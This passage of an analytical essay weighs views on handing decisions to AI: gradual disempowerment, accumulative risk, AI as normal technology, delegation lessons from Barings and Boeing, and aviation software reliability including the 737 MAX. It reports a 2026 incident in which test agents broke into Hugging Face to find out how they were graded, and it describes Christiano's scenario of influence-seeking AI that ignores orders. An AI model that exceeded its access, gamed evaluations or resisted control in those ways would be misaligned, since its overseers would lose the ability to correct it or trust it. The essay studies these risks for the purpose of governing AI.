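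*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces, too, might not detect small losses of control until they had already given up authority. It suggests tracking these losses over time, with long-running studies or methods similar to forecasting. But it concedes that gradual disempowerment still lacks a clear formal definition, which leaves researchers unsure what to track.

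Still, AI is in some ways easier to observe than a human office. An AI agent can record each of its actions, which few officials ever did, and an organisation could use these records to count the decisions that no person examined. If the handover goes unnoticed, it may be mostly because nobody has a reason to count them.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though not automatically. People keep them responsive partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these institutions cannot run without human work and thought. This second influence is easy to overlook because every large society so far has had it.

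Kulveit and colleagues expect both kinds of influence to weaken if AI takes over the work. Where an institution already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. Trouble in one institution then spreads to the others. Eventually people might be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

People have economic influence because employers need their labour and businesses want them to spend their wages. A firm may lose workers if it mistreats them and will lose customers if it makes things nobody wants. If AI does most of the work, wages fall as a share of income. Businesses then have less reason to produce what ordinary people want and more reason to supply one another.

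*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, finds this unconvincing as it stands. It points out that income that no longer goes to workers has to go to somebody. By default it would go to the owners of capital, who are people, and governments could tax any income that AIs received. The more likely result is that a small number of people become very powerful. It estimates that extreme concentration of power is about ten times more likely than the disempowerment of everyone by AI that does what its developers intended.

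One could reply that ownership is only formal authority. *What failure looks like* describes investors who own ever more profitable companies and sometimes try to use the profits to change the world, but whose advisers merely persuade them that they have succeeded. But this reply works only if the advisers mislead their clients, so it assumes AI that does not serve its owners faithfully. The objection seems right about the owners, but everybody else would have lost their influence whether it passed to machines or to shareholders.

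Culture has depended on people even more fundamentally, because ideas needed living people to hold them and pass them on. A movement that ruined or killed all its followers therefore tended to die out. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce a growing share of what people read, watch and talk to. Ideas could then spread without keeping anyone alive or productive, for example because they hold attention. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that this constraint would disappear, but expects people to remain the audience. It predicts that those who chose harmful material would visibly do worse, and that others would copy the people who were flourishing. This is plausible for harms that show up quickly in someone's life, but less so for a slow change in what a whole society regards as normal.

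The state needs people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, so they depend less on taxing their citizens and often give them less say. A state that could tax AI companies and automate its offices and police would be in a similar position, and it would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. The precedent is only suggestive. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, so the need for taxes is not the only thing that gives citizens a say.

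People who lose out in one of these areas have usually been able to turn to another. Workers with little bargaining power voted for labour laws, and citizens with a bad government organised through churches, newspapers and unions. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could close these routes at the same time. Companies that earn their money from AI can pay for political influence, a government that relies on their taxes has reason to protect them, and people surrounded by AI-made material may come to see the arrangement as natural.

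Large companies and bureaucracies were making decisions that nobody wanted long before AI, and most people have had very little influence over them, but these organisations still needed people to run them. They could do only what their staff were able to think of and willing to carry out. Clerks could refuse an order, leak it or carry it out slowly, and employers had to keep enough people healthy and educated to do the work. This dependence on staff was never a very strong protection, and Robodebt ran for years although some of the agency's own employees had raised concerns. But it did set a limit, which would disappear if an organisation needed no staff.

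That reply helps the argument but limits what the precedents can support. Earlier automation replaced some workers in organisations that still needed others. These cases are therefore evidence that organisations come to depend more on automation and become less able to work without it, but they can't show what happens when an institution needs no people at all, because no such institution has ever existed.

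### Risks that accumulate

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes another way small steps could end in disaster. She contrasts decisive risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with accumulative risk, in which many lesser harms weaken society until some further event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. These harms include manipulation, false information, insecure computer systems, surveillance and lost jobs, which people usually discuss separately as social or ethical problems.

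Suppose a hospital, its drug supplier and a courier firm all use AI to schedule their work. While each still has staff who can arrange deliveries by telephone, an outage at one delays the others by a day. Once all three have let those staff go, the same outage can stop deliveries. Someone reviewing any one of these decisions might have judged the risk acceptable, because the danger came from all three together.

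In the process *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, people could lose influence while their society went on growing richer and working smoothly, whereas in Kasirzadeh's account a society loses its resilience and would eventually break down. Observers who watched only for crashes, or only for changes in who makes decisions, could therefore miss one of the two processes. Kasirzadeh does not try to say where the critical threshold lies, so her hypothesis explains how small harms could lead to collapse but not how near any society is to it.

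### Without an ill-intentioned machine

None of this requires an AI that seeks power. The two brokers ended up worse off because each could gain at the other's expense, even if their programs worked exactly as intended. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that authority in government would pass to AI through a series of reasonable decisions rather than a coup. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) attributes the handover to institutions that set priorities by what attracts attention. Once AI systems allocate resources in this way, the institutions see human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and remove it.

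This handover may, however, require AI that falls somewhat short of serving people well. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that truthful and loyal AI advisers would warn people about what was happening and help them prevent it. The most distinctive version of the handover therefore involves AI that seeks no power but flatters its users, or plays down distant risks because they prefer not to hear about them. The critic thinks this kind of AI might not last long, because people could set millions of AI researchers to work on correcting it.

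Good advice would not always be enough. Both brokers may know that they would earn more if they both went back to checking orders, but either would lose out by doing so alone, so they need a binding agreement. The critic thinks the few governments and companies that control the most advanced AI could reach one fairly easily, because they will deal with one another repeatedly. Thousands of smaller firms would need a regulator.

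People can also give up a decision and be better off. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that refusing to hand decisions to more capable AI that really did serve people could be a grave mistake, like letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on the everyday use of AI models, likewise treats deference to AI as harmful only when it leaves people with a distorted picture of the world or with judgements and actions that are not really their own. The paper connects this to the wider economy through competition. Teams of people and AI could drive people working without AI out of business by producing work more cheaply, even if that work reflected human values less well.

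The second half of *What failure looks like* combines the handover view with the claim that AI differs in kind from earlier automation. Christiano thinks training could produce AI systems that seek influence, because such systems would perform well in training in order to gain it. At first they would mostly make themselves useful, and organisations would give them more to do. Later, during a war or a serious cyberattack, many automated systems might fail together and leave people unable to recover. Or there might be no visible disaster, and military leaders would one day give an order and find it ignored.

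The combined account requires less of the AI than a sudden takeover does, because people would already have given it much of the access it would otherwise have to seize. It also weakens the case for expecting people to learn from accidents. If people are good at correcting small failures, Christiano warns, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them enough to act.

### Whether people would resist

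Kasirzadeh compares society to a frog that stays in the pot because the water heats up slowly. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh model only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss of influence makes the next more likely. He argues that they leave out feedback in which a change provokes efforts to stop it, and so describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition.

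Workers have often opposed new machinery. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to corrupt training data, and strikes by writers. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than earlier workers did. He also doubts that AI would spread in the same way everywhere, because countries differ in their laws, labour markets and politics.

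Jedlička calls a sharp turn of this kind a "social singularity". A technological singularity is a point at which AI advances beyond human control or understanding. A social singularity could come earlier, when enough people expect such AI and act in ways that change how companies develop it or whether governments permit it. Predictions of disaster might then lead people to prevent it.

This is a strong objection to the view that the handover is bound to run its course, but a weaker one to the account of its steps. Resistance works best against the pressure from rivals, because a law or a collective agreement can bind competitors together. The limits on the use of AI that Hollywood's writers won in 2023 covered the major studios at once, so accepting them put no studio at a disadvantage to the others. Resistance alone does not restore lost skills or redesign the things that people have built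 around a machine.

Jedlička also describes forces that would make withdrawal harder. People whose jobs and investments depend on AI could become what he calls "AI loyalists" and defend it. He accepts that early choices can lock a society in, as with Britain's railways. Parliament settled a dispute over track width in 1846, which shows that politics can direct a technology, but changing the width later would have meant rebuilding lines and trains. The Luddites' direct effect was also short-lived, and the factories kept their looms.

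The two sides disagree less than the criticism suggests. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, and they want research on how to tell when AI is helping people and when it is displacing them. Jedlička concedes that some paths could end in disempowerment, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt. A revolt that the authorities suppressed could even strengthen the existing order. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful about timing, because a slow process gives people a chance to study the problem and respond as it develops.

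Robodebt gives that hope some support. The people it harmed received letters demanding money, so they knew they had been harmed and whom to blame, and the government eventually gave way. People who lose influence gradually receive no such notice. If they do not object until the machine has done serious damage, they will be in the same position as the benefits agency in its fifth year, when going back costs £20 million instead of £2 million.

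## The view that delegated authority can be kept within bounds

People who hold the third view doubt that many organisations would leave it that late. Airlines, brokers and governments have given machines authority for decades. After the best-known failures, people worked out what had gone wrong and changed the machine, the rules or both. The machines were not always safe, but institutions could correct them, and supporters of this view expect such institutions to cope with AI as well.

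*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the fullest statement of this view. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change a great deal over decades. They regard it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They exclude military AI and do not try to predict what comes after the period they describe.

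### Why costly mistakes slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and deciding to use those products. A method can improve suddenly without anyone giving a machine new authority.

Where mistakes can cause serious harm, developers have to learn from real use, and they can expand that use only gradually. AlphaZero, a chess program, learned the game in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repetition, as better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which developers used to improve the cars again. This took over two decades because safety limited how much larger each round could be than the last.

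Tests before release can also mislead. Epic sold hospitals a program for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own trials. In use it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but hospitals needed a warning before that point. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the case to explain why organisations are wary of complex models. It also shows that some hospitals were not wary enough, since they were using the program when its faults came to light.

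People change their habits slowly even where little is at stake. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but so rarely that it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are now more than two years old. Slow adoption also would not prove that the precedents apply because, as *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues, a slow transformation can still differ in kind from earlier ones.

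*AI as Normal Technology* also argues that competition need not make companies careless. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore the cost of accidents, but they stopped when regulation shifted that cost to them. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was part of the reason. Four companies, counting Tesla, are a small sample, and Waymo also had a very rich parent company.

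Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently from transport. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and if it was, its maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about what harm recommendation algorithms have done, so social media companies had little reason to make them safer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

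### Between approving everything and approving nothing

A company could have a person approve every action its AI takes, or it could trust the AI to make the safety decisions itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think each approach has a limited role. Requiring approval for every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving actions without checking them or the company loses business to a less careful rival. People who expect a gradual handover make much the same argument, but Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful because they see many other ways to keep control.

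Auditors can examine a system before and during use. Monitoring software can call in a person when the system behaves unexpectedly, and a fail-safe can put it into a safe state when it breaks. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Under the computer security principle of "least privilege", each person or program gets only the access its task requires.

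Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices. The agent can pay only suppliers that staff have approved, up to £5,000 at a time and £50,000 a day. The bank holds each payment for 24 hours so staff can cancel it. The agent has delegated authority, but it can't pay out more than £50,000 in a day, whatever goes wrong inside it. This limit works even if nobody understands the agent, which partly answers the objection about opacity. But the bank must enforce the limit, and the agent must have no way to raise it, approve suppliers or reach another account.

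Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to extend authority in stages. They imagine a robot whose owner asks it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the owner would switch it off long before giving it anything important to run. They treat an AI that behaves well only until it gains power as an engineering problem, because developers can examine its internal workings and use other AI to detect deception.

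They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the question. AI Futures Project objects to putting risks in this category and then giving them low priority. A recent asteroid scare supports that objection. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and they immediately took further measurements, which resolved the uncertainty.

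### When the controls fail

Governments could try to prevent disasters by restricting who may have powerful AI, for example by requiring licences or banning models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation and mostly oppose it. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, so the restrictions would have to become increasingly severe. If everyone depended on a few permitted models, a flaw in one could affect all its users at once, much as malware spread through Windows computers in the 2000s.

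They prefer resilience, which is a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. Measures that build it include early warning systems, compulsory reporting of failures, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for whatever an attacker might target. Most of these measures would be useful whoever turns out to be right about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, partly because there is no useful class of similar past events to base them on. This is in some tension with their own use of history. They can consistently treat earlier technologies as evidence of how fast organisations change and not of how likely a catastrophe is, but then those precedents can't show that a catastrophe is unlikely.

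*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the same pair, adds a precedent from computer security. Programs that find security flaws have outperformed unaided people for years. They were free to download, and defenders used them to repair their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the internet's early years were still painful, with 15-year-olds bringing down major websites. They also concede that attackers needn't wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that governments have done little to build resilience because it requires many public bodies to work together.

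Much of this argument concerns criminals misusing AI rather than organisations handing decisions to it. A resilient benefits agency would keep a fallback, such as caseworkers who can still assess a claim. But the gradual handover of decisions to AI is said to erode such fallbacks, so the agency can't assume that resilience will protect it from that handover.

### Lessons from managing people and agencies

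Managers have long had to delegate to people they can't watch all the time. Spinellis (2026), in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, argues that delegating to an AI agent is neither wise nor reckless in itself, and that much of the resistance to it looks like a moral panic. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 because its trader Nick Leeson had hidden enormous losses. Leeson effectively controlled both the trading and the office that processed the trades, and nobody was clearly responsible for supervising him. The inquiry found fault with managers who had failed to understand the business, separate the two jobs or act on warnings, rather than with delegation as such.

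Boeing's 787 airliner project ran nearly three years late and billions of dollars over budget because the company relied on suppliers around the world to deliver large finished sections. Spinellis concludes that an organisation must keep enough expertise to specify the work, judge the result and replace the supplier.

For AI agents, Spinellis recommends tests, restricted access, points at which a person reviews the work, audit trails, spending limits and actions that are easy to undo. Organisations should delegate tasks that are bounded, observable, reversible and open to objective checks. They should not delegate important work that none of their staff could assess, or final responsibility for safety-critical decisions, legal judgements or irreversible financial transactions.

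Robodebt would have failed this test, because deciding what someone owes the state is a legal judgement. Algorithmic trading is harder to classify, because a completed trade is usually final, yet brokers let programs make thousands of trades and rely on caps on their size. A strict limit on losses may therefore be a reasonable substitute for reversibility when only the firm's own money is at stake.

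Current AI agents often fail the requirement that people be able to observe their work. Unger and Narayanan say in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026) that developers generally judge agents by their final output and don't show users the intermediate steps. They propose "white box" agents that show their sources, assumptions and uncertainties, so that people can intervene partway through. Such agents would need training data on how professionals work, which is plentiful for programming but scarce in law and medicine.

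Spinellis admits that agents lack many of the safeguards that people bring to a job. A person may hesitate, object or notice that a formally correct instruction is absurd, but an agent often won't. It can also turn a small misunderstanding into thousands of identical errors. Managers know the signs of evasion and inexperience in people, but they don't know the signs that an agent has fabricated evidence or reasoned fluently from a false premise. The company that supplies the model can change it without telling anyone. Even separating trading from checking, the remedy for Barings, is weaker if the agents doing the two jobs are copies of one model.

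Legislatures face a harder problem than most managers because they delegate to agencies that know more than they do. An agency may also drift from its purpose, for instance because the industry it regulates has captured it. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on American administrative law, the rules by which Congress and the courts control such agencies. In Caputo's view, advanced AI also knows more than the people delegating to it and may have different aims, and the paper asks when people could let AI help to govern AI.

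When Congress delegates authority to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be very explicit if the question is a major one. Caputo suggests that people delegating to AI should likewise state a limited purpose. They might keep the most serious matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, under human design or close human instruction. An AI could, for example, research and propose the threshold at which a company must fully evaluate a model's risks, and an accountable person would then accept or reject the proposal.

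Courts often can't judge whether an agency's technical decision is right, so they check how the agency reached it. They ask whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons, not a justification invented afterwards. Agencies must also announce proposed rules and let the public comment. Caputo would require AI systems to give reasons and respond to human comments. People would also have to approve very large changes, such as a big shift in how a company divides its safety testing.

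Procedural checks are of little use if the stated reasons for a decision are not the real ones. Caputo hopes that, by studying how AI models work and monitoring their written reasoning, people will eventually learn more about an AI's reasons than courts can learn about an official's. Caputo also calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law does not fit many of the problems of AI governance. Speed is an obvious difference, because a public consultation can take months. That makes it suitable for setting the rules an agent works under, but not for the thousands of decisions the agent makes under them.

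### What changed in 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was graded. Kapoor and Narayanan revised their position in response, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They wrote that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

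These admissions weaken the original argument in two places. Slow adoption gave no protection, because these agents did harm without any customer having to adopt them. The plan to extend authority in stages assumes that it is safe to fail in the early stages, but these agents did damage during a test.

Kapoor and Narayanan still think known control methods would have prevented the break-in. They add that the agents were bad at hiding their actions, and that the public reacted fiercely while the harm was fairly small, which is how they expect people to learn about AI's dangers. But they say controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that will take research, tools that companies can readily use, and changes in how those companies are run. They also want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do.

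Their view of how fast society will change has shifted less. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to go on improving quickly but think human and organisational change will determine how fast it transforms society. They take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers by leading agents, although AI had improved rapidly at tasks with checkable answers. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" recursive self-improvement or something similar makes the future unlike the past. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that statement, since they expect such a break with the past.

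### Which assumptions held in the older cases

The view that delegated authority can be kept within bounds assumes that organisations bear the consequences of their own errors, that people learn about a system as fast as they extend its use, and that the system stays within the limits they set.

| | Organisation bore the cost | Learning kept up | System stayed within its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
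| Trading | Knight Capital did, but the Flash Crash also hurt other investors | Partly: new curbs followed the crash | Yes, where firms had set effective limits |
| Flight | Boeing paid heavily, but passengers had died | Mostly, but a second 737 MAX crashed before Boeing changed the software | Yes, but the limits were badly chosen |
| Welfare | Recipients bore it first, and the government repaid money later | No: Robodebt ran for years | Yes, but the rule was wrong |

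None of these systems searched for ways around its limits. The program on the 737 MAX acted on a false sensor reading, and Robodebt applied the rule its designers had written. Better rules would have prevented the harm in both cases, which is the best reason to think that delegated authority can be kept within bounds.

Discretion is also where AI agents differ most from earlier automation. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) calls an agent's freedom to choose how it carries out a task "delegated discretion". Developers train agents to persist when a task is difficult, and in the Hugging Face case the agents used their discretion to expand their own access. AI Futures Project argues that control won't be enough without alignment, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan think developers' extra money would do more good if spent on control. The break-in can't settle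 this disagreement, because OpenAI's controls were poor. Equally capable agents under good controls would be a better test.

The assumption about costs failed in welfare for a reason the social media example doesn't cover. Robodebt's victims knew whom to blame, but they couldn't switch to another government. People harmed by an AI company may have trouble even knowing whom to blame. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list inquiries into the Hugging Face break-in by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. They warn that investigators who concentrate on "rogue" agents instead of management's decisions may give OpenAI a defence. *AI as Normal Technology* concedes that a very powerful company might "take down civilization with it", and it would then be too late to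 make the company pay.

Those who expect a gradual handover say the most about learning. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay on applying safety engineering to AI, describes loss of control as a gradual and possibly self-reinforcing process, so people must watch for weakening controls as well as for the AI's mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks of autonomy to be "a natural check against ceding too much control", but this check weakens as AI improves. A company whose agent wrongly pays one invoice in 100 will gladly pay for audits and trained staff. If the agent errs once in 100,000, both will seem wasteful, although the company would need them more than ever if the agent failed. Regulators can still require such precautions, as they do in aviation. Robodebt is a less encouraging precedent because the government would have had to impose them on itself.

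## Does a good record justify more authority? The case of flight control

Software has moved the control surfaces of airliners for decades, and accidents are very rare. Aviation regulators have long insisted on precautions that might look wasteful given such a good record. Good performance alone was never enough to justify the software's authority, because nobody could have watched it for long enough before giving it that authority. Engineers and regulators also relied on knowing how the software worked, which is much harder with AI.

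### A target of one in a billion

Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an airliner, the manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail and ranks them by the harm they would do. The worst category, "catastrophic", covers failures that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, and such a failure must be so unlikely that it is not expected to happen during the whole life of all aircraft of that type. The guidance puts this at about one in a billion per flight hour.

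The target dates back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them, which gave an allowance of one in ten million hours for all such failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally, giving each one in a billion hours. The target therefore applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, not to the aircraft as a whole, and it depends on very round guesses. The FAA keeps it because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

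The target makes most sense for parts such as pumps and sensors, which wear out at rates engineers can measure. Software doesn't wear out. A faulty program is faulty from the first day and fails when it receives certain inputs. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) pointed out that the target excluded software faults. Regulators instead look at how the manufacturer developed the software.

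The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which has five levels. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, and someone independent must check 33 of them. Level D has 26, and level E, for software that cannot affect safety, has none. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), a developer should satisfy every objective for the assigned level.

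The work behind these objectives depends on fixed requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, divide the checking of conventional systems into steps. Engineers first establish that the requirements would keep the aircraft safe if the software met them. They then show that the detailed specification matches the requirements, that the code matches the specification, and that any code the specification doesn't call for does no harm. Each step needs a written statement of what the software should do.

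Rapita's table also lists a failure rate for each level, with one in a billion for level A. Completing level A's 71 objectives does not show that software fails that rarely, because it does not measure a failure rate. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a passage saying that the available methods did not give trustworthy results.

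### What failure-free hours can show

Suppose a machine has a constant failure rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If it does run that long without failing, engineers can reject, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would have made such a run less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate they cannot reject is given by

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/n

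Engineers who run a flight-control system for 3,000 hours without a failure can say that its failure rate is probably no worse than one per 1,000 hours. To say the same of one per billion hours, they would need 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years with one machine, or about 340 years with a thousand machines running together.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked through a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would have to run one copy of a system that met this target for more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

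Testers could not save enough time by correcting each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement, according to Butler and Finelli's analysis of data from six programs. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs at the first stage of testing and on less than 0.1 per cent by the sixth. If that trend continued, it would meet the target after 23 corrections. But the remaining faults rarely show, and finding the last of the 23 would take hundreds of thousands of years. Across the six programs, the equivalent figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

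Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. A correction can also introduce a new and worse fault, so engineers can't simply add the hours before a correction to the hours after it.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone should expect after a perfect run if they knew nothing else about the system. On their assumptions, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours with probability

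t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a good record is the only evidence, there is an even chance that it will last as long again, but only a one in 11 chance that it will last ten times as long again. Such a record therefore justifies only a modest extension of authority.

Knowing a program's design as well as its record can greatly change how long people should expect it to run without failing. Suppose reviewers have examined a program and are 95 per cent confident that it contains no dangerous faults. If it then runs for n hours without failing, Bloomfield and Rushby say, people can reasonably expect another 10n hours without failure. The probability is at least 96 per cent, however often a fault, if there is one, would cause a failure. For someone who has only the record, it is 9 per cent. At the 96 per cent minimum, nearly all the confidence comes from the review, and the failure-free hours add about one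 percentage point.

This also lets regulators approve an aircraft without first demonstrating a billion hours of safe flight. A new fleet might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing could be enough if the reviewers' confidence is justified. A safe first year supports a second year with more aircraft. The first passengers take a somewhat greater risk than later ones, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider acceptable as long as the risk is low enough at every stage. Airlines must report incidents promptly, and the FAA can order corrections or ground a fleet.

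The weak point is the 95 per cent figure. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that the industry had collected little evidence about how well its recommended practices worked. Nobody had counted, for instance, how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes that expensive analyses that put the probability of an accident very low are "so often wrong". The long safety record of airliners does suggest that design assurance works for flight software, but much of that evidence arrived after regulators had decided to trust it.

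### The 737 MAX

Older machines were simpler than a language model, but not always simple enough to understand fully. The FAA accepts that engineers may be unable to test a complex aircraft system exhaustively or even to list all its possible states. Test results also generalise less reliably in software than in other engineering. A bridge that holds ten tonnes will hold five, whereas a program that handles two inputs correctly can fail on one between them. The equations of flight help engineers predict how an aircraft will behave between two tested speeds, but they do not guarantee that the code will work correctly there.

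Even a simple function can be dangerous once it is part of an aircraft. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the program that pushed down the nose of Boeing's 737 MAX, was narrow and deterministic. It read the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and if the angle was too high, it lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees at a time. During development Boeing extended it to lower speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also reset and act again, so several movements could add up. The review that the FAA (2021) published before returning the aircraft to service lists both these repeated commands and the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor as safety issues.

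On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, faulty sensors on both planes triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

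Boeing had given MCAS more authority without a safety review to match. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces part of the reason to a meeting in 2013. Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to "greater certification and training impact", so they decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, a system already on earlier 737s. A Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf agreed.

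The committee's Democratic majority staff, who wrote the report, concede that this description was technically accurate and that Boeing did sometimes tell the FAA that MCAS was new. They do not decide whether Boeing's later omissions were deliberate, but the omissions mattered. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the changes to MCAS, including its much greater power to lower the nose, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

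Courthouse News reports that FAA staff involved in the flight tests had heard about the revision, while certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training told the inspector general that they had not. The FAA first made its own detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) reports that an international panel of regulators found that MCAS had never been evaluated as a complete function in the certification documents.

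Boeing had also relied on pilots to deal with a malfunction, but it was wrong about how quickly they would react. One of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had not shared this with the FAA, and that the FAA had let the company remove references to MCAS from the flight crew's manual. Pilots can also lose skill when automation does most of the flying, as *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023) notes, but practice would have only partly prepared them for a system the manual did not describe.

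The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. For a modified aircraft, that process starts from the existing safety assessment and focuses on what has changed. If officials think a function is a small extension of a familiar one, they have little reason to assess it from scratch.

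MCAS thus benefited from a record that belonged to other systems. The MAX was the thirteenth model of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Littlewood and Strigini give the probability of another success after n successes in n attempts, when nothing else is known, as (n + 1)/(n + 2). Even if all 12 earlier models had met the required standard, this formula would leave a one in 14 chance that the thirteenth would not. The formula also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and software engineers have no agreed measure of that similarity.

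The investigations led the FAA to put more emphasis in its guidance on documenting failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them, as Congress required in 2020. The case supports the view that institutions can learn, but it also shows that a good reputation can lead people to overlook a change in authority. That second lesson applies to AI because it depends on how people review changes, not on how the machine works. If a company raises an AI agent's spending limit tenfold, it should review the agent again, even if the model is the same.

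### What a record of AI behaviour leaves out

The calculations above assume that the machine stays the same, that it will meet the same kinds of situation as before, and that it behaves the same way in tests as in use. Aircraft software meets these conditions fairly well, but AI agents often meet none of them.

Each new version of an AI model is a much larger change than fixing one fault. A company that wants to apply an old version's record to a new one therefore has to show that the two versions behave alike.

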